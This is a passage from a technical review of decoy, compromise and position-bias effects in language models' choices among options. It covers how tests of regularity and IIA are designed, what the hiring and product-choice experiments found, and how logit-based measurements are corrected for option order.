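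To measure the size of a decoy's effect, a researcher needs to sample at a positive temperature or read the logits, because at temperature zero the answer shows only which option has the highest logit. If A's logit is 2.00 and B's is 1.99, a shift of 0.02 nats towards B changes the answer from A to B. If A is a full nat ahead, even a shift of 0.9 nats does not change it.

### Averaging over prompts

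A researcher who tests headphones, beers and flats will probably want to average the results. If the target's share doesn't rise in any prompt, its average share can't rise either, for the same reason that a fixed mixture of regular personas is regular. So if the average rises, at least one prompt violates regularity.

A decoy can violate regularity in some prompts even when it lowers the target's average share. Suppose it raises the target's share from 40% to 55% in one prompt and lowers it from 60% to 40% in another. The average falls from 50% to 47.5% despite the 15-point violation in the first prompt. Looking at each prompt separately would reveal the violation, but testing a hundred prompts at the 5% level could produce up to five false alarms on average even if none violated regularity, so the researcher has to correct for the number of tests.

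The average must also give each prompt the same weight on both lists. Suppose the target's share is 80% for headphones and 20% for beers, with or without a decoy. With 100 runs of each product on the shorter list, the pooled share is 50%. If the longer list has 150 runs for headphones and 50 for beers, the pooled share is 65%, although the decoy changed nothing. In simulations with the relative share, Katsimpokis and colleagues found that pooling unequal numbers of choices could create a false effect or hide a real one. Averaging the separate shares avoided both errors.

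Katsimpokis and colleagues also repeat an older warning that pooled data can show context effects that no individual shows, if people fall into groups with strong but different preferences. Pooling can create violations of IIA in this way, as the car and the buses showed, but it can't create violations of regularity as long as the same mix of people or personas answers both lists.

### Position bias

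*Position bias* is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list or its label. Its effect depends on the question. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option exam questions and varied the position of the correct answer. When the models answered directly, accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, but by only 3.6 for GPT-5.2. For DeepSeek-V4, the gap fell from 8.1 points to 1.5 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Larger models can still have a large bias, as GPT-5.2 did on questions in Chinese, where the gap was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

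An exam question has a right answer, which limits the influence of position. Decoy experiments usually start with two options that are about equally attractive to the model, so position can determine the choice. Buchanan and Foster showed models the same investment portfolio twice, once as option A and once as option B. An unbiased model would give each letter half the probability. GPT-4o gave one letter about 99.5%, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 gave one letter practically all of it. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at roughly 58% to 42%. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so the bias may be smaller in models that reason first.

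In other studies of pairs, position bias ranges from slight to overwhelming. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), in which models chose between two texts, position decided the choice for between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models picked the first of two persuaders between 45% and 58% of the time. A rate near 50% doesn't rule out position bias, because opposing biases can cancel out. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), reversing the order of each pair changed the answer for 8.8% of pairs in one set of questions and 8.5% in another. In the first set, the changes mostly favoured the second option, while in the other they were nearly balanced between the two positions.

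### How position bias changes as the list grows

The position a model favours may change when a list grows from two options to three. Yin and colleagues asked three older models to choose paint colours for a child's room, showing the colours in every order. In pairs, the models tended to pick the first colour when both were good and the second when both were poor. In lists of three, GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero always picked the middle colour from one mediocre set, while Llama 3 8B split its choices evenly between the first and last positions for a set of fairly good colours.

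The bias towards early positions becomes stronger on much longer lists. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models between 5 and 160 candidates, with the correct answer equally likely to be in any position. With 160 possible medical diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, and Qwen3-30B made 46%. The bias remained when the early candidates had the high numbers, so the models were responding to position rather than to small numbers. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, also became less accurate as the list grew, choosing the correct diagnosis 98.5% of the time from 5 candidates, 77.5% from 160 and 49% from 640, though accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the loss was due to position.

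Recommendations show a similar trend at moderate list lengths. In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025), a score for how consistent recommendations were when the candidates were reordered fell from 0.67 with 10 candidates to 0.55 with 20. By contrast, *CCD-Bench* (2025) reports negligible position bias with ten options, but that figure combines 17 models, and a preference for early positions in some could offset a preference for late ones in others. *SCOPE* (2025) compared lists of four and five options and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured middle positions in both, so adding an option doesn't always change the pattern.

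### When averaging over orders fails

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the question with the options in every possible order and average each option's share of choices. With two options, each comes first half the time. With three, there are six orders, and each option appears in each position in two of them.

Suppose a model choosing between two pairs of headphones, A and B, always picks the one listed first. Averaged over both orders, each gets 50%. When a third pair, C, is added, the model stops relying on position and picks B, the better pair, 90% of the time in every order. B's average share rises by 40 points, although C has not made B any more attractive. The table compares the orders in which C comes last.

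| Order of A and B | B's share, list of two | B's share, list of three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0% | 90% | +90 points |
| B, then A | 100% | 90% | −10 points |
| Average | 50% | 90% | +40 points |

The prompt that lists A first produces a real violation of regularity. This counts against explanations based on stable utilities with fixed noise or on a fixed mixture of personas. But any third option that lengthened the list would have done the same, so the violation isn't an attraction effect.

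This case is more plausible if a 50–50 average over both orders can hide a preference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models express indifference by always picking A or always picking B, so averaging both orders correctly records a tie. Averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting unseen choices. However, Yin and colleagues found that some of these ties conceal a preference. At temperature 0, their models chose the same position in at least 98% of colour pairs, regardless of the colours. At temperature 1, the same models showed a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of twelve pairs. A longer list may therefore reveal a preference that position hides in a list of two.

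Averaging over option orders can fail to remove position bias even if the bias never changes. Yin and colleagues give an example with utilities of 5 and 5.1 and a bonus of 0.2 for the option listed first. In a pair, the first option always wins, so each option averages 50% across the two orders. Adding a third option that is too poor to win even with the bonus creates six orders. The better of the original two wins the two orders in which it comes first and the two in which the third option does, so its average share rises to four sixths, or 67%.

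Keeping the third option last prevents this, since A and B stay in the same places. Rajput and colleagues treat this as the conservative comparison. When the added option resembled the wrong answer, it shifted the log-odds towards the right answer by 0.10 nats if it came last and 0.18 if it came first. But if a model favours both ends of a list, as Llama 3 8B did with colours, an option added at the end takes that advantage from the option that was previously last, and adding it in the middle is safer.

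### Controls that separate attraction from position

The simplest control is to report each order separately. An attraction effect should raise B's share whether B comes before or after A, unless that share is already close to 100%. A large rise in one order and a fall in the other, as in the table, suggests that position bias has weakened. If the shares in the pair are all close to 0% or 100%, the researcher can raise the temperature, as Yin and colleagues recommend, so that a change in either direction can be seen.

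A second control replaces the decoy with a neutral third option, such as headphones that are clearly worse than both A and B. If B also rises to 90% with the neutral option, the decoy has added nothing. The decoy's effect is best measured against the neutral option because even an irrelevant option can affect the choice. Rajput and colleagues added an unrelated news topic to lists of banking requests. It received at most 0.1% of the probability, but the log-odds between the original options typically moved by about 0.2 nats, more than ordinary variation between calls explained. Buchanan and Foster used an option worse than both originals and found shifts in all twelve models. They suggest that the same sensitivity to position causes the shifts, but the models' scores for position sensitivity and for the shifts correlate only weakly, at about 0.24.

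The researcher can also add a copy of A. This lengthens the list without offering anything new, so a model that treats the copies as one option should choose B as often as before. In the worked case, B's share would still jump, which would show that the list's length affects the choice. Rajput and colleagues tried something close to this with Jev by adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The right answer's average probability fell from 65.6% to 64.0%, so an extra line alone made little difference.

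Finally, the researcher can use two decoys on separate lists, C, which is worse than B, and F, which is worse than A. Attraction raises B's share on the first list and A's on the second, whereas the effect of length favours the same option on both. Katsimpokis and colleagues favour designs with two lists of three because the number of options stays constant. Although neither list contains the other, together they test regularity even if the researcher never offers A and B alone. Under regularity, B's share with C can't exceed its share in that pair, and neither can A's share with F. The shares in the pair add up to at most 100%, so B's share with C and A's share with F can't add up to more than that either. If B gets 52% of all answers when C is present and A gets 55% when F is present, the sum is 107%, so at least one decoy must have raised its target's share. In the worked case, B gets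 90% on both lists and A gets at most 10%, so the sum stays within the limit.

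## Experiments with written choice sets: attraction, compromise and similarity

The simplest way to look for decoy effects in a language model is to write the options into a prompt, ask for a choice and count the answers. The two most detailed experiments of this kind compare the target's share of all answers with and without a decoy, so they test regularity as well as IIA. Both used models released in 2023 or earlier, and tests of newer models are scarce.

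### Choosing products before and after instruction tuning

In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues asked whether the training that makes a language model helpful also gives it human-like biases. A *pretrained* model has only learned to continue text. *Instruction tuning* trains it further on requests paired with good responses, and developers often add training on people's ratings of its answers. They compared pretrained and tuned models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families. They also included GPT-4, whose pretrained version OpenAI never released.

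The prompts followed the design of Huber and colleagues, with phones, frying pans, cars and properties described by price and quality rating. In one example, the first phone costs $130 and has a rating of 40, while the second costs $350 and has a rating of 60. The decoy costs $438 and also has a rating of 60, so the second phone is cheaper and just as good. Combining four wordings, a range of prices and every order of the options gave 432 prompts with two options and 5,184 with three. Each product makes up the same fraction of both sets, so pooling the products doesn't distort the comparison. Both printed examples offer "three phone brands", but one lists only two. If the real prompts did the same, the two-option prompts contained a false statement.

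The *bias score* is the target's share of all answers when the decoy is present minus its share when the decoy is absent, so a positive score violates regularity. The tuned models always wrote the most probable answer, so their choice shares are fractions of prompts rather than of repeated runs. For the pretrained models, which tended to reply with more questions, Itzhak and colleagues calculated which possible answer was most probable.

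The table gives the scores in percentage points. One asterisk means p < 0.05, and two mean that the score was significant for only some of the four products. The last column is calculated from the other two and explained below.

| Model | Training | More expensive target | Cheaper target | Sum of the two targets' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | Pretrained | −15* | −17* | 68% |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction-tuned | −13* | −8* | 79% |
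| DaVinci-003 | Tuned, with human feedback | −2 | +8** | 106% |
| T5 | Pretrained | +2 | −15* | 87% |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction-tuned | −18* | +20* | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | Pretrained | +3 | −5* | 98% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | +24** | −3** | 121% |
| DaVinci-003, one example in prompt | Tuned, with human feedback | 0 | +3 | 103% |
| GPT-4, one example in prompt | Tuned, with human feedback | +38* | +5 | 143% |

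No pretrained model has a significant positive score. Four tuned models do, but each for only one of the two targets. DaVinci-003's rise of 8 points shrank to 3 points, which was not significant, when the prompt began with an unrelated example question and answer. The prompts for GPT-4 also included such an example, because the model sometimes declined to choose without one.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies the bias. However, zero is a misleading baseline for the pretrained models. DaVinci almost always chose the last option, whichever product it was. A model that always does this picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −17, the same as random guessing. A tuned model that always chose its favourite product, regardless of position or decoy, would score 0. That is 17 points higher without any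 decoy effect, so some of the apparent increase in bias may only mean that tuned models respond more to what the options are.

Tuning didn't always raise the score either. From T5 to Flan-T5, the score rose by 35 points for the cheaper target and fell by 20 for the more expensive one. Size also had a mixed effect. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored higher than the 3-billion version for the cheaper target and lower for the more expensive one. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that they read answers from pretrained and tuned models differently, which might have influenced the results.

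### The shares behind the scores

The tables give only changes in the target's share, but Flan-T5's actual shares can be reconstructed because Itzhak and colleagues mention that, with two options, it chose the more expensive product almost 100% of the time. A decoy for that product therefore lowered its share to about 82%, and the lost choices went to the decoy, which cost even more. This behavior is odd but consistent with regularity, and a persona that likes high prices would do the same. A decoy for the cheaper product raised that product's share from almost nothing to about 20%, which violates regularity.

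For the other models, the two scores can be combined. Without a decoy, the two products' shares add up to 100%, provided every answer is valid. Adding both scores to 100% therefore gives the cheaper product's share with its own decoy plus the more expensive product's share with its own decoy. Under regularity, this sum can't exceed 100%. It also wouldn't exceed 100% if a longer list simply favoured the same product whichever decoy was added.

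GPT-4's sum is 143% and Mistral-7B-Instruct's is 121%, so a general effect of list length explains neither well. The more expensive product gained 38 points with GPT-4, so it must have started at 62% or less. The sums for Flan-T5 and DaVinci-003 are too close to 100% to support much of a conclusion, especially without standard errors. DaVinci's sum of 68% is almost exactly the 67% that would result from always choosing the last option.

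The evidence comes from only four products, so the thousands of prompts that vary a price or the wording are not independent tests. For DaVinci-003, the effect on properties grew with the price gap between target and competitor. Adding more example questions to the prompt steadily reduced the decoy scores of Mistral-7B-Instruct but did not clearly change those of DaVinci-003. A single figure for the decoy effect in any of these models would therefore depend heavily on the prompts.

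Later authors have sometimes overgeneralized this result. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), which models shopping by AI agents, cites Itzhak and colleagues as showing that instruction-tuned models exhibit the decoy effect, and compares this with shifts of 20–30% in human choices. Three of the tuned models had scores at least that large, but only for one target each, and DaVinci-002 had no positive scores.

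### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a fair and experienced recruiter. One task was to hire a nurse. The target had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while the competitor had six and three. The decoy, with two and five, was worse than the target on both. The prompt called the two qualifications equally important and asked for a one-letter answer.

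The six jobs were nurse, house cleaner, welder, full-stack developer, mechanical engineer and social psychologist. For the last two, a degree replaced one kind of experience. In those cases, the target had a PhD and three years' experience, the competitor a bachelor's degree and six years, and the decoy a master's degree and two years.

For GPT-3.5, Valkanova and Yordanov read the probability of each letter and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100%, to give shares of valid answers. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available, so they sampled 100 answers at a temperature of 1 for each of the six orders of the candidates, or 600 per choice set. They measured the change in the target's own share and noted that a rise violates regularity.

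The decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4 (p < 0.01). The average effect was larger with GPT-4. Valkanova and Yordanov plot the shares but don't tabulate them, so the exact effect sizes are not available. The decoy made no significant difference when GPT-4 chose a mechanical engineer, but the test could have missed a small effect. If the target started at 50%, a test with 600 independent answers per list and a 1% significance threshold would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about ten percentage points.

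### What happened in each order

The averages combine very different results from different candidate orders. GPT-4 often chose the same candidate in nearly every run of a given prompt, even though the candidates were meant to be equally attractive. In one nurse prompt, which listed the decoy first, the competitor second and the target third, the target's share rose from close to zero without the decoy to almost 100% with it, which is nearly the largest possible violation of regularity. But adding the decoy also moved the target from second place to third. If GPT-4 tended to choose the first of two candidates but the last of three, position alone could produce the same increase.

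With GPT-3.5, the target's share consistently fell when the order was target, competitor, decoy, so the rise in the average must have come from other orders. This order is one of the two that put the decoy last, and those two best separate attraction from position. The candidates seem to have kept their letters when the decoy was absent, since GPT-3.5's probabilities for the two-candidate prompts differ between orders that would give identical prompts if the letters had been reassigned.

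Valkanova and Yordanov also varied the decoy, and those results are harder to explain by position. If they had used only one decoy per job, these details would make the result fragile.

### The map of decoy positions

They gave the third candidate every possible combination of qualifications. Experience ranged from one to eight years and degrees had five levels, so there were 64 combinations for most jobs and 40 for the two that involved a degree. The target gained when only the target was better than the third candidate on both qualifications, and likewise for the competitor. When both were better, adding the third candidate made little difference.

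All these lists contain three candidates in the same six orders, so list length can't explain why the gain switches from target to competitor. The map is therefore better evidence of attraction than the first experiment.

The map also shows that the null result for the mechanical engineer depended on the decoy's position. When the decoy had a PhD like the target, instead of a master's degree, GPT-4 chose the target significantly more often. Dozens of positions were tested, but this result is less likely to be due to chance because it fits a pattern. For jobs with a degree, the effect was strongest when the decoy and the target had the same degree. For jobs with two kinds of experience, it was strongest when the decoy was worse on both. GPT-3.5 responded to decoys in a small region of the map, while GPT-4 responded more strongly and over a wider area.

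Some of the newcomers were better than the target, so a recruiter should have hired them. Valkanova and Yordanov therefore made them ineligible by giving them no work permit, which the job required. An attractive but unavailable option like this is called a *phantom decoy*. A phantom that is better than the target can make people choose the target more often, and the models showed a similar but less consistent effect.

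A phantom, here the candidate without a permit, allows a stricter test than an ordinary decoy. If the model never chooses the phantom, both prompts offer the same two candidates. Stable utilities with fixed noise and a fixed mix of personas then each predict identical shares, so a rise or a fall in the target's share would count equally against them. If the model sometimes hires the phantom by mistake, that could lower the target's share, and only a rise would be informative.

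### Signs of a compromise effect

The target has three years of the first kind of experience and six of the second, while its competitor has six and three. A newcomer with one and eight years is worse than the target on the first qualification and better on the second, which makes the target the middle candidate. Newcomers like this raised the target's share with GPT-4. Valkanova and Yordanov see strong indications of a compromise effect in GPT-4 and weaker ones in GPT-3.5.

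They measured the target's own share, so this would be the stronger kind of compromise effect, which violates regularity. But their evidence is the colour of a few squares on the map, and they report no separate test for those squares.

They also found that the target's share fell sharply when the added candidate had the most balanced qualifications of the three. They suggest that the added candidate was now the compromise. The drop is consistent with regularity, since a mix of rankings would also produce it if many of them put balanced candidates first.

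### The decoy's gender and a warning

In another experiment, the target and competitor had opposite genders, which the prompt indicated only with "his" or "her". The decoy was either male or female. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped both male and female targets significantly more when it had the same gender as the target (p < 0.01). Valkanova and Yordanov say at one point that the decoy worked only when the genders matched, but they also say that a decoy of either gender almost always helped a male target. A male decoy lowered a female target's share in two of the six jobs.

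Gender was irrelevant to the job, and the prompt told the model to judge candidates only by their skills and experience. One explanation is that two candidates are easier to compare when they match in other ways, so the target's superiority is more obvious. With GPT-4, the decoy's gender made no significant difference on average. In three jobs it did not change the size of the attraction effect, while in the other three a matching decoy helped more if its gender was also the usual one for the occupation. With only six jobs, this pattern may be a coincidence.

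Valkanova and Yordanov also tried to reduce the bias with a long warning that explained decoys and phantoms, defined regularity and gave an example involving interpreters. It advised the model to compare candidates in pairs, ignore inferior ones and take its time. On average, the warning made no significant difference to either model. With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the bias for house cleaners and social psychologists but slightly increased it for the other jobs.

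This is weaker evidence that warnings fail than it may seem. With six jobs and a 1% threshold, the average change would have to be about 1.6 times its standard deviation across jobs to be significant. The models also had to reply with one letter, so they could not write out the comparisons the warning recommended. The same limits apply to another test, in which four descriptions of the recruiter's role, from five words to a paragraph long, produced no significant differences.

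### Similarity and repulsion

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for four effects: similarity, attraction, compromise and repulsion (where the decoy hurts the option it was meant to help). They report that the models consistently showed all four "qualitatively", although the pattern across decoy positions differed somewhat from that in humans. When they asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons instead of a choice, the answers also depended on the other options in the set.

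Xie and colleagues published this work as a one-page abstract that doesn't name the models or give sample sizes or choice shares, so readers can't tell which effects violated regularity. The abstract also mentions "semantic choice probability prompts". If this means that the models had to state how likely each choice was, the results measure those stated probabilities rather than how often the models made each choice.

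If attraction and repulsion depend on where the decoy is, both can occur in one model, and averaging over positions could hide them. Repulsion may also be present in the other two studies. Mistral-7B's score for the cheaper target was −5. If the decoy took less than 5% of the answers, the competitor must have gained, which would be a repulsion effect and a violation of regularity. The published scores don't include the decoy's share, so we can't tell whether this happened. The same uncertainty applies to the female candidates who lost share in GPT-3.5's choices when a male decoy was added.

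Similarity effects have received less attention in experiments that count choices. Rajput and colleagues found that a new option draws probability mainly from the option it resembles, but they measured this in log-odds, which tests IIA. The effect would be difficult to isolate with Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring design. Adding a candidate with two years of the first kind of experience and seven of the second should lower the target's share through a similarity effect, because the two are closely alike, but raise it through a compromise effect, because the target becomes the middle candidate. A change in the target's share would show only which effect was stronger.

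### Why credibility ratings can't test regularity

In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024), nine language models rated the credibility of medical information on a five-point scale, with 45 runs per prompt. People rated the same kind of material in a separate experiment. Liu and He report decoy effects in both models and people, with more widespread effects among the models.

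A model's ratings can change without changing which option it would choose. Suppose a model gives a reliable article an average rating of 3.9 and a misleading one 2.4, and these rise to 4.1 and 2.9 when a much worse article is added. The misleading article gains half a point because it looks better by comparison, which might matter to a patient who reads it. But the reliable article is still ahead, and a model that had to choose the most credible article might pick it just as often as before. Both ratings can rise because they don't have to add up to a fixed total, whereas two choice shares that add up to 100% can't both rise.

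Liu and He could have turned ratings into choices by counting how often each article received the highest score, though a five-point scale would produce many ties. To test regularity, they would also have needed to compare a list with a shorter one contained in it. Their control condition instead replaced the decoy with a random article, which is a sensible way to rule out effects of length but gives two lists of the same size, neither containing the other.

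One published table gives identical averages for Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B, and another lists the first table's Claude 3 Sonnet averages under Llama-3-70B. These look like copying errors, so the results for those three models are doubtful.

### Newer models

*A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios* (Goel, 2026) reports a decoy effect in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The temperature was zero, so a changed answer may reflect only a tiny shift between two options with nearly equal probabilities.

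The largest recent dataset of product choices can't be used to test regularity. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) describes 140,000 trials based on 100 products from 20 sectors, such as a chef's knife from the kitchen sector. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five versions of each product at increasing prices. In each trial, a model chooses between a standard version and a better but more expensive premium one. The surrounding story changes, for example from paying with a gift card to paying from a bank account, but there are always two options, so the trials can't show how adding an option changes the choice.

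The dataset would be easy to extend. Adding the fourth version to a choice between the second and third would make the third the middle option and test for a compromise effect. Adding a version that costs more than the third but is no better would test for attraction. Even one such list for each product would cover 25 times as many products as Itzhak and colleagues did.

The most important gap in the evidence concerns reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. The closest evidence comes from choices between gambles, where *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared reasoning models with conversational ones. The reasoning models behaved more rationally. Unlike the conversational models, they weren't affected by the order of the gambles or by whether the outcomes were framed as gains or losses. Comparisons between related open models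 suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a major cause of the difference.

If reasoning models also ignore order when choosing products or job candidates, researchers will have less trouble separating attraction from position bias. Decoys could still affect these models, though. A model can calculate a gamble's average payoff, which doesn't change when a third gamble is added. But it can't calculate how much sound quality is worth $50, so it has to choose between two pairs of headphones some other way. It might notice that one pair clearly beats the decoy and give that as its reason for choosing it, as Simonson proposed that people do.

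In a few other studies, the choosers are simulated people. In the traffic simulation from *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), adding a third road that almost nobody took raised another road's share from 55% to 66%. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tests attraction and compromise effects in simulated consumers.

### Variation between runs and between prompts

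Random utilities and persona mixtures are both supposed to explain why a model gives different answers to the same question, but much of the variation in these experiments is between different questions. The tuned models that Itzhak and colleagues tested at zero randomness would have given the same answer every time, so a share of 60% means that the target won in 60% of the prompts. GPT-4's answers as a recruiter did involve randomness, but the result was often nearly the same in all 100 runs of a prompt. If it always chose the target in three of the six option orders and always chose the competitor in the other three, the average would be 50% without any visible disagreement between personas.

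A regularity violation still counts against both explanations. But a researcher can learn little about what the decoy changed from a prompt where the target's share jumps from 0% to 100%, because the answers did not vary before the decoy was added. A prompt where the target is chosen in 50% of runs without the decoy, with the options in a single order, would be more useful, because the researcher could see whether the decoy changed a few runs or nearly all of them.

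Even then, the shares would be ambiguous. Suppose a decoy raises the target's share from 50% to 60% with the order held constant. The decoy may have increased the share of runs in which the model adopts a persona that always picks the target. Or a single set of preferences may have shifted slightly towards the target. Both would produce the same count of letters. Valkanova and Yordanov asked only for a letter, and the products experiment measured only which option the model named, so the data from either study can't distinguish between these explanations.

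## Tests that read choice probabilities directly

Estimating choice shares by counting answers takes many runs. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a rise of 0.2 nats in the log-odds of B against A takes about 1,240 answers from each list if A and B start with equal shares, and about 7,100 if B starts at 95%.

A researcher who can read the model's logits can get exact choice probabilities from one run of the prompt without the added option and one run with it. Any rise in an existing option's probability when the new option is added violates regularity, so the researcher needs no significance test for that prompt. This method works only when the model answers with a single token, without reasoning first.

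Exact shares also make regularity very easy to reject. Almost any extra line in the prompt will move the logits slightly, and when the added option takes almost no share, even a tiny shift between the existing options violates regularity. The size of the shift therefore matters more than whether it occurs.

### A portfolio worse than both others

Buchanan and Foster tested whether twelve language models have stable attitudes to risk. Each prompt asked the model to choose between portfolios with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. For seven models with published weights, the researchers read the logits directly. Google's interface supplied probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces did not, so the researchers estimated the choice probabilities of two GPT-4o models and two Claude models by collecting 50 answers for each list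 of three portfolios.

The softmax probabilities for any single prompt fit a random-utility model exactly, whatever the logits are, so one prompt can't show that the utilities are stable. Buchanan and Foster therefore checked whether the difference between two portfolios' logits stayed the same when they added a third portfolio to the list.

The third portfolio always had a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. Suppose portfolio A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. A third portfolio that returns 4% with a standard deviation of 25% is worse than both on return and risk, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. An attraction decoy for B might return 11% with a standard deviation of 25%. It would be worse than B in both respects, but its return would be higher than A's.

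The experiment therefore tests whether an irrelevant option changes the odds. There is no prediction about which original portfolio should gain, so even a large change would not be an attraction effect. The published scores also give only the size of each change, not its direction, so readers could not use them to detect a consistent shift towards, say, the riskier portfolio.

### Correcting for order and scoring the shift

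Most of these models strongly favour one letter when two portfolios are identical, so Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders. Suppose a model's logit for the first portfolio is 0.5 nats higher because of what it offers, and the letter A adds 1 nat to whichever portfolio it labels. The logit of A then exceeds that of B by 1.5 nats when A is the first portfolio, and by 0.5 nats when the portfolios swap places. The part due to the portfolio itself is half the difference between these two gaps, or 0.5 nats. Buchanan and Foster applied a similar correction to the lists of three.

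This correction removes the position bias completely only if the bias is the same in both orders. Buchanan and Foster found that in several models the bias varied with the portfolios' return and risk, so some of it may remain.

Their *IIA index* converts the change in corrected log-odds, D, into a score between 0 and 1:

index = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)).

An index of 1 means that adding the third portfolio made no difference. If the two original portfolios were equally likely to be chosen before the addition, the index is twice the losing portfolio's share afterwards, counting only choices between those two. An index of 0.92 therefore means that a 50–50 split would become 54–46, and an index of 0.122 means that it would become 94–6.

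The formula |D| = ln(2/index − 1) converts an index back into a shift. The table lists the resulting shifts for the seven models whose logits were available. Because the published index is an average over many prompts and the formula is convex, each result is a lower bound on the model's average shift. The last two columns use Buchanan and Foster's estimate of how much each model's logits change per point of utility, where one point is worth roughly one percentage point of expected return.

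| Model | IIA index | Shift (nats) | Nats per point of utility | Shift in points of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.48 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 0.25 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.644 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 4.2 |

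Gemma 4 has the lowest index and Llama 3.1 8B the highest, but this ranking depends heavily on the scale of the logits. Gemma 4's logits respond almost forty times as strongly to a better return as Llama's do. When the shift is measured in points of utility, Gemma 4's is the smallest of the seven models and Llama's is the second largest. Llama's index is high partly because its logits respond so little to anything in the portfolios.

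A fine-tuning experiment supports this reading. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but logit scales of 1, 2 and 4 nats per point of utility. The index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 to 0.496 as the scale increased. The shift in nats grew faster than the scale, from 0.10 to 0.29 to 1.11, so dividing by the scale is only a rough correction.

The five commercial models scored from 0.301 (GPT-4o) to 0.802 (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), with both Claude models at about 0.50. Noise lowers the index for the four sampled models, so even a sampled model that obeyed IIA perfectly would score below 1. The standard error of log-odds estimated from 50 answers is 0.28 nats at an even split and larger at uneven splits.

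### Stable rankings and unstable strengths

All twelve models scored perfectly on *monotonicity*. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, it received the higher probability after the correction for order. The models could still score poorly on IIA because monotonicity depends only on which portfolio has the higher probability. In a related set of pairs, the portfolio that was better on both return and risk led by an average of 6.1 nats, so a shift of one or two nats would rarely reverse the order. When the fitted utilities were equal, the average gap was only 1.8 nats, and a shift of that size could easily change the choice.

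Rewording the prompt changed the scores without removing the effect. Gemma 4's index was 0.281 with a compact table and 0.260 with more neutral wording, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 0.84 and 0.92. Training can reduce the effect. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match a target attitude to risk, the index was 0.355 for one target and 0.587 for another. The scores rose to 0.948 and 0.800 when they added penalties for several kinds of inconsistency, including changes in the odds when a worse third portfolio appeared. They also changed some other details of the training at the same time.

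### From the IIA index to regularity

Buchanan and Foster don't test regularity, and they don't publish the third portfolio's share, which the log-odds bound requires, but their fitted utilities give a rough estimate of that share. If the third portfolio is 5 points of utility worse than the weaker of the two originals, the gap for Gemma 4 is 7.4 nats, and the model would choose the third portfolio about once for every 1,650 times it chose the weaker original. Regularity would then allow the log-odds between the originals to shift by less than 0.001 nats, however uneven their shares were. The actual shift averaged at least 2.7 nats.

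Gemma 4 therefore very probably violated regularity on many prompts. This inference assumes that the fitted utilities also describe the lists of three portfolios. Position bias could raise the third portfolio's share in some orders and so widen the permitted range.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a gap of 5 points is only 0.2 nats, so by the same calculation the third portfolio would take about 29% of choices if the two original portfolios were equally likely to be chosen. Regularity would then allow a shift of up to 0.87 nats, well above the observed shift of 0.16 nats. Both models violate IIA, but only Gemma 4's violation is strong evidence against stable utilities with fixed noise or a fixed mixture of personas.

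### Adding one label to a list of two

Rajput and colleagues give better evidence about regularity because they published how much probability the added option received. They asked Jev to classify 2,500 short texts: banking requests, requests from a second collection with 150 categories, and news stories. For each text, the two-label list contained the right label and the wrong label that Jev had given the most probability in an earlier run.

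The researchers pre-registered their hypotheses, texts, added options and analysis before the first measurement, so they could not choose whichever analysis produced an effect. The whole study took 299,463 calls and cost $6.79.

Jev returns probabilities in steps of 1%, so log-odds are unreliable when an option's probability is close to zero. Rajput and colleagues added half a percentage point to each probability before taking the ratio. They also measured shifts only for the 647 texts on which both labels had received at least 5% in the earlier run. These texts, about a quarter of the total, are the ones on which Jev was least certain.

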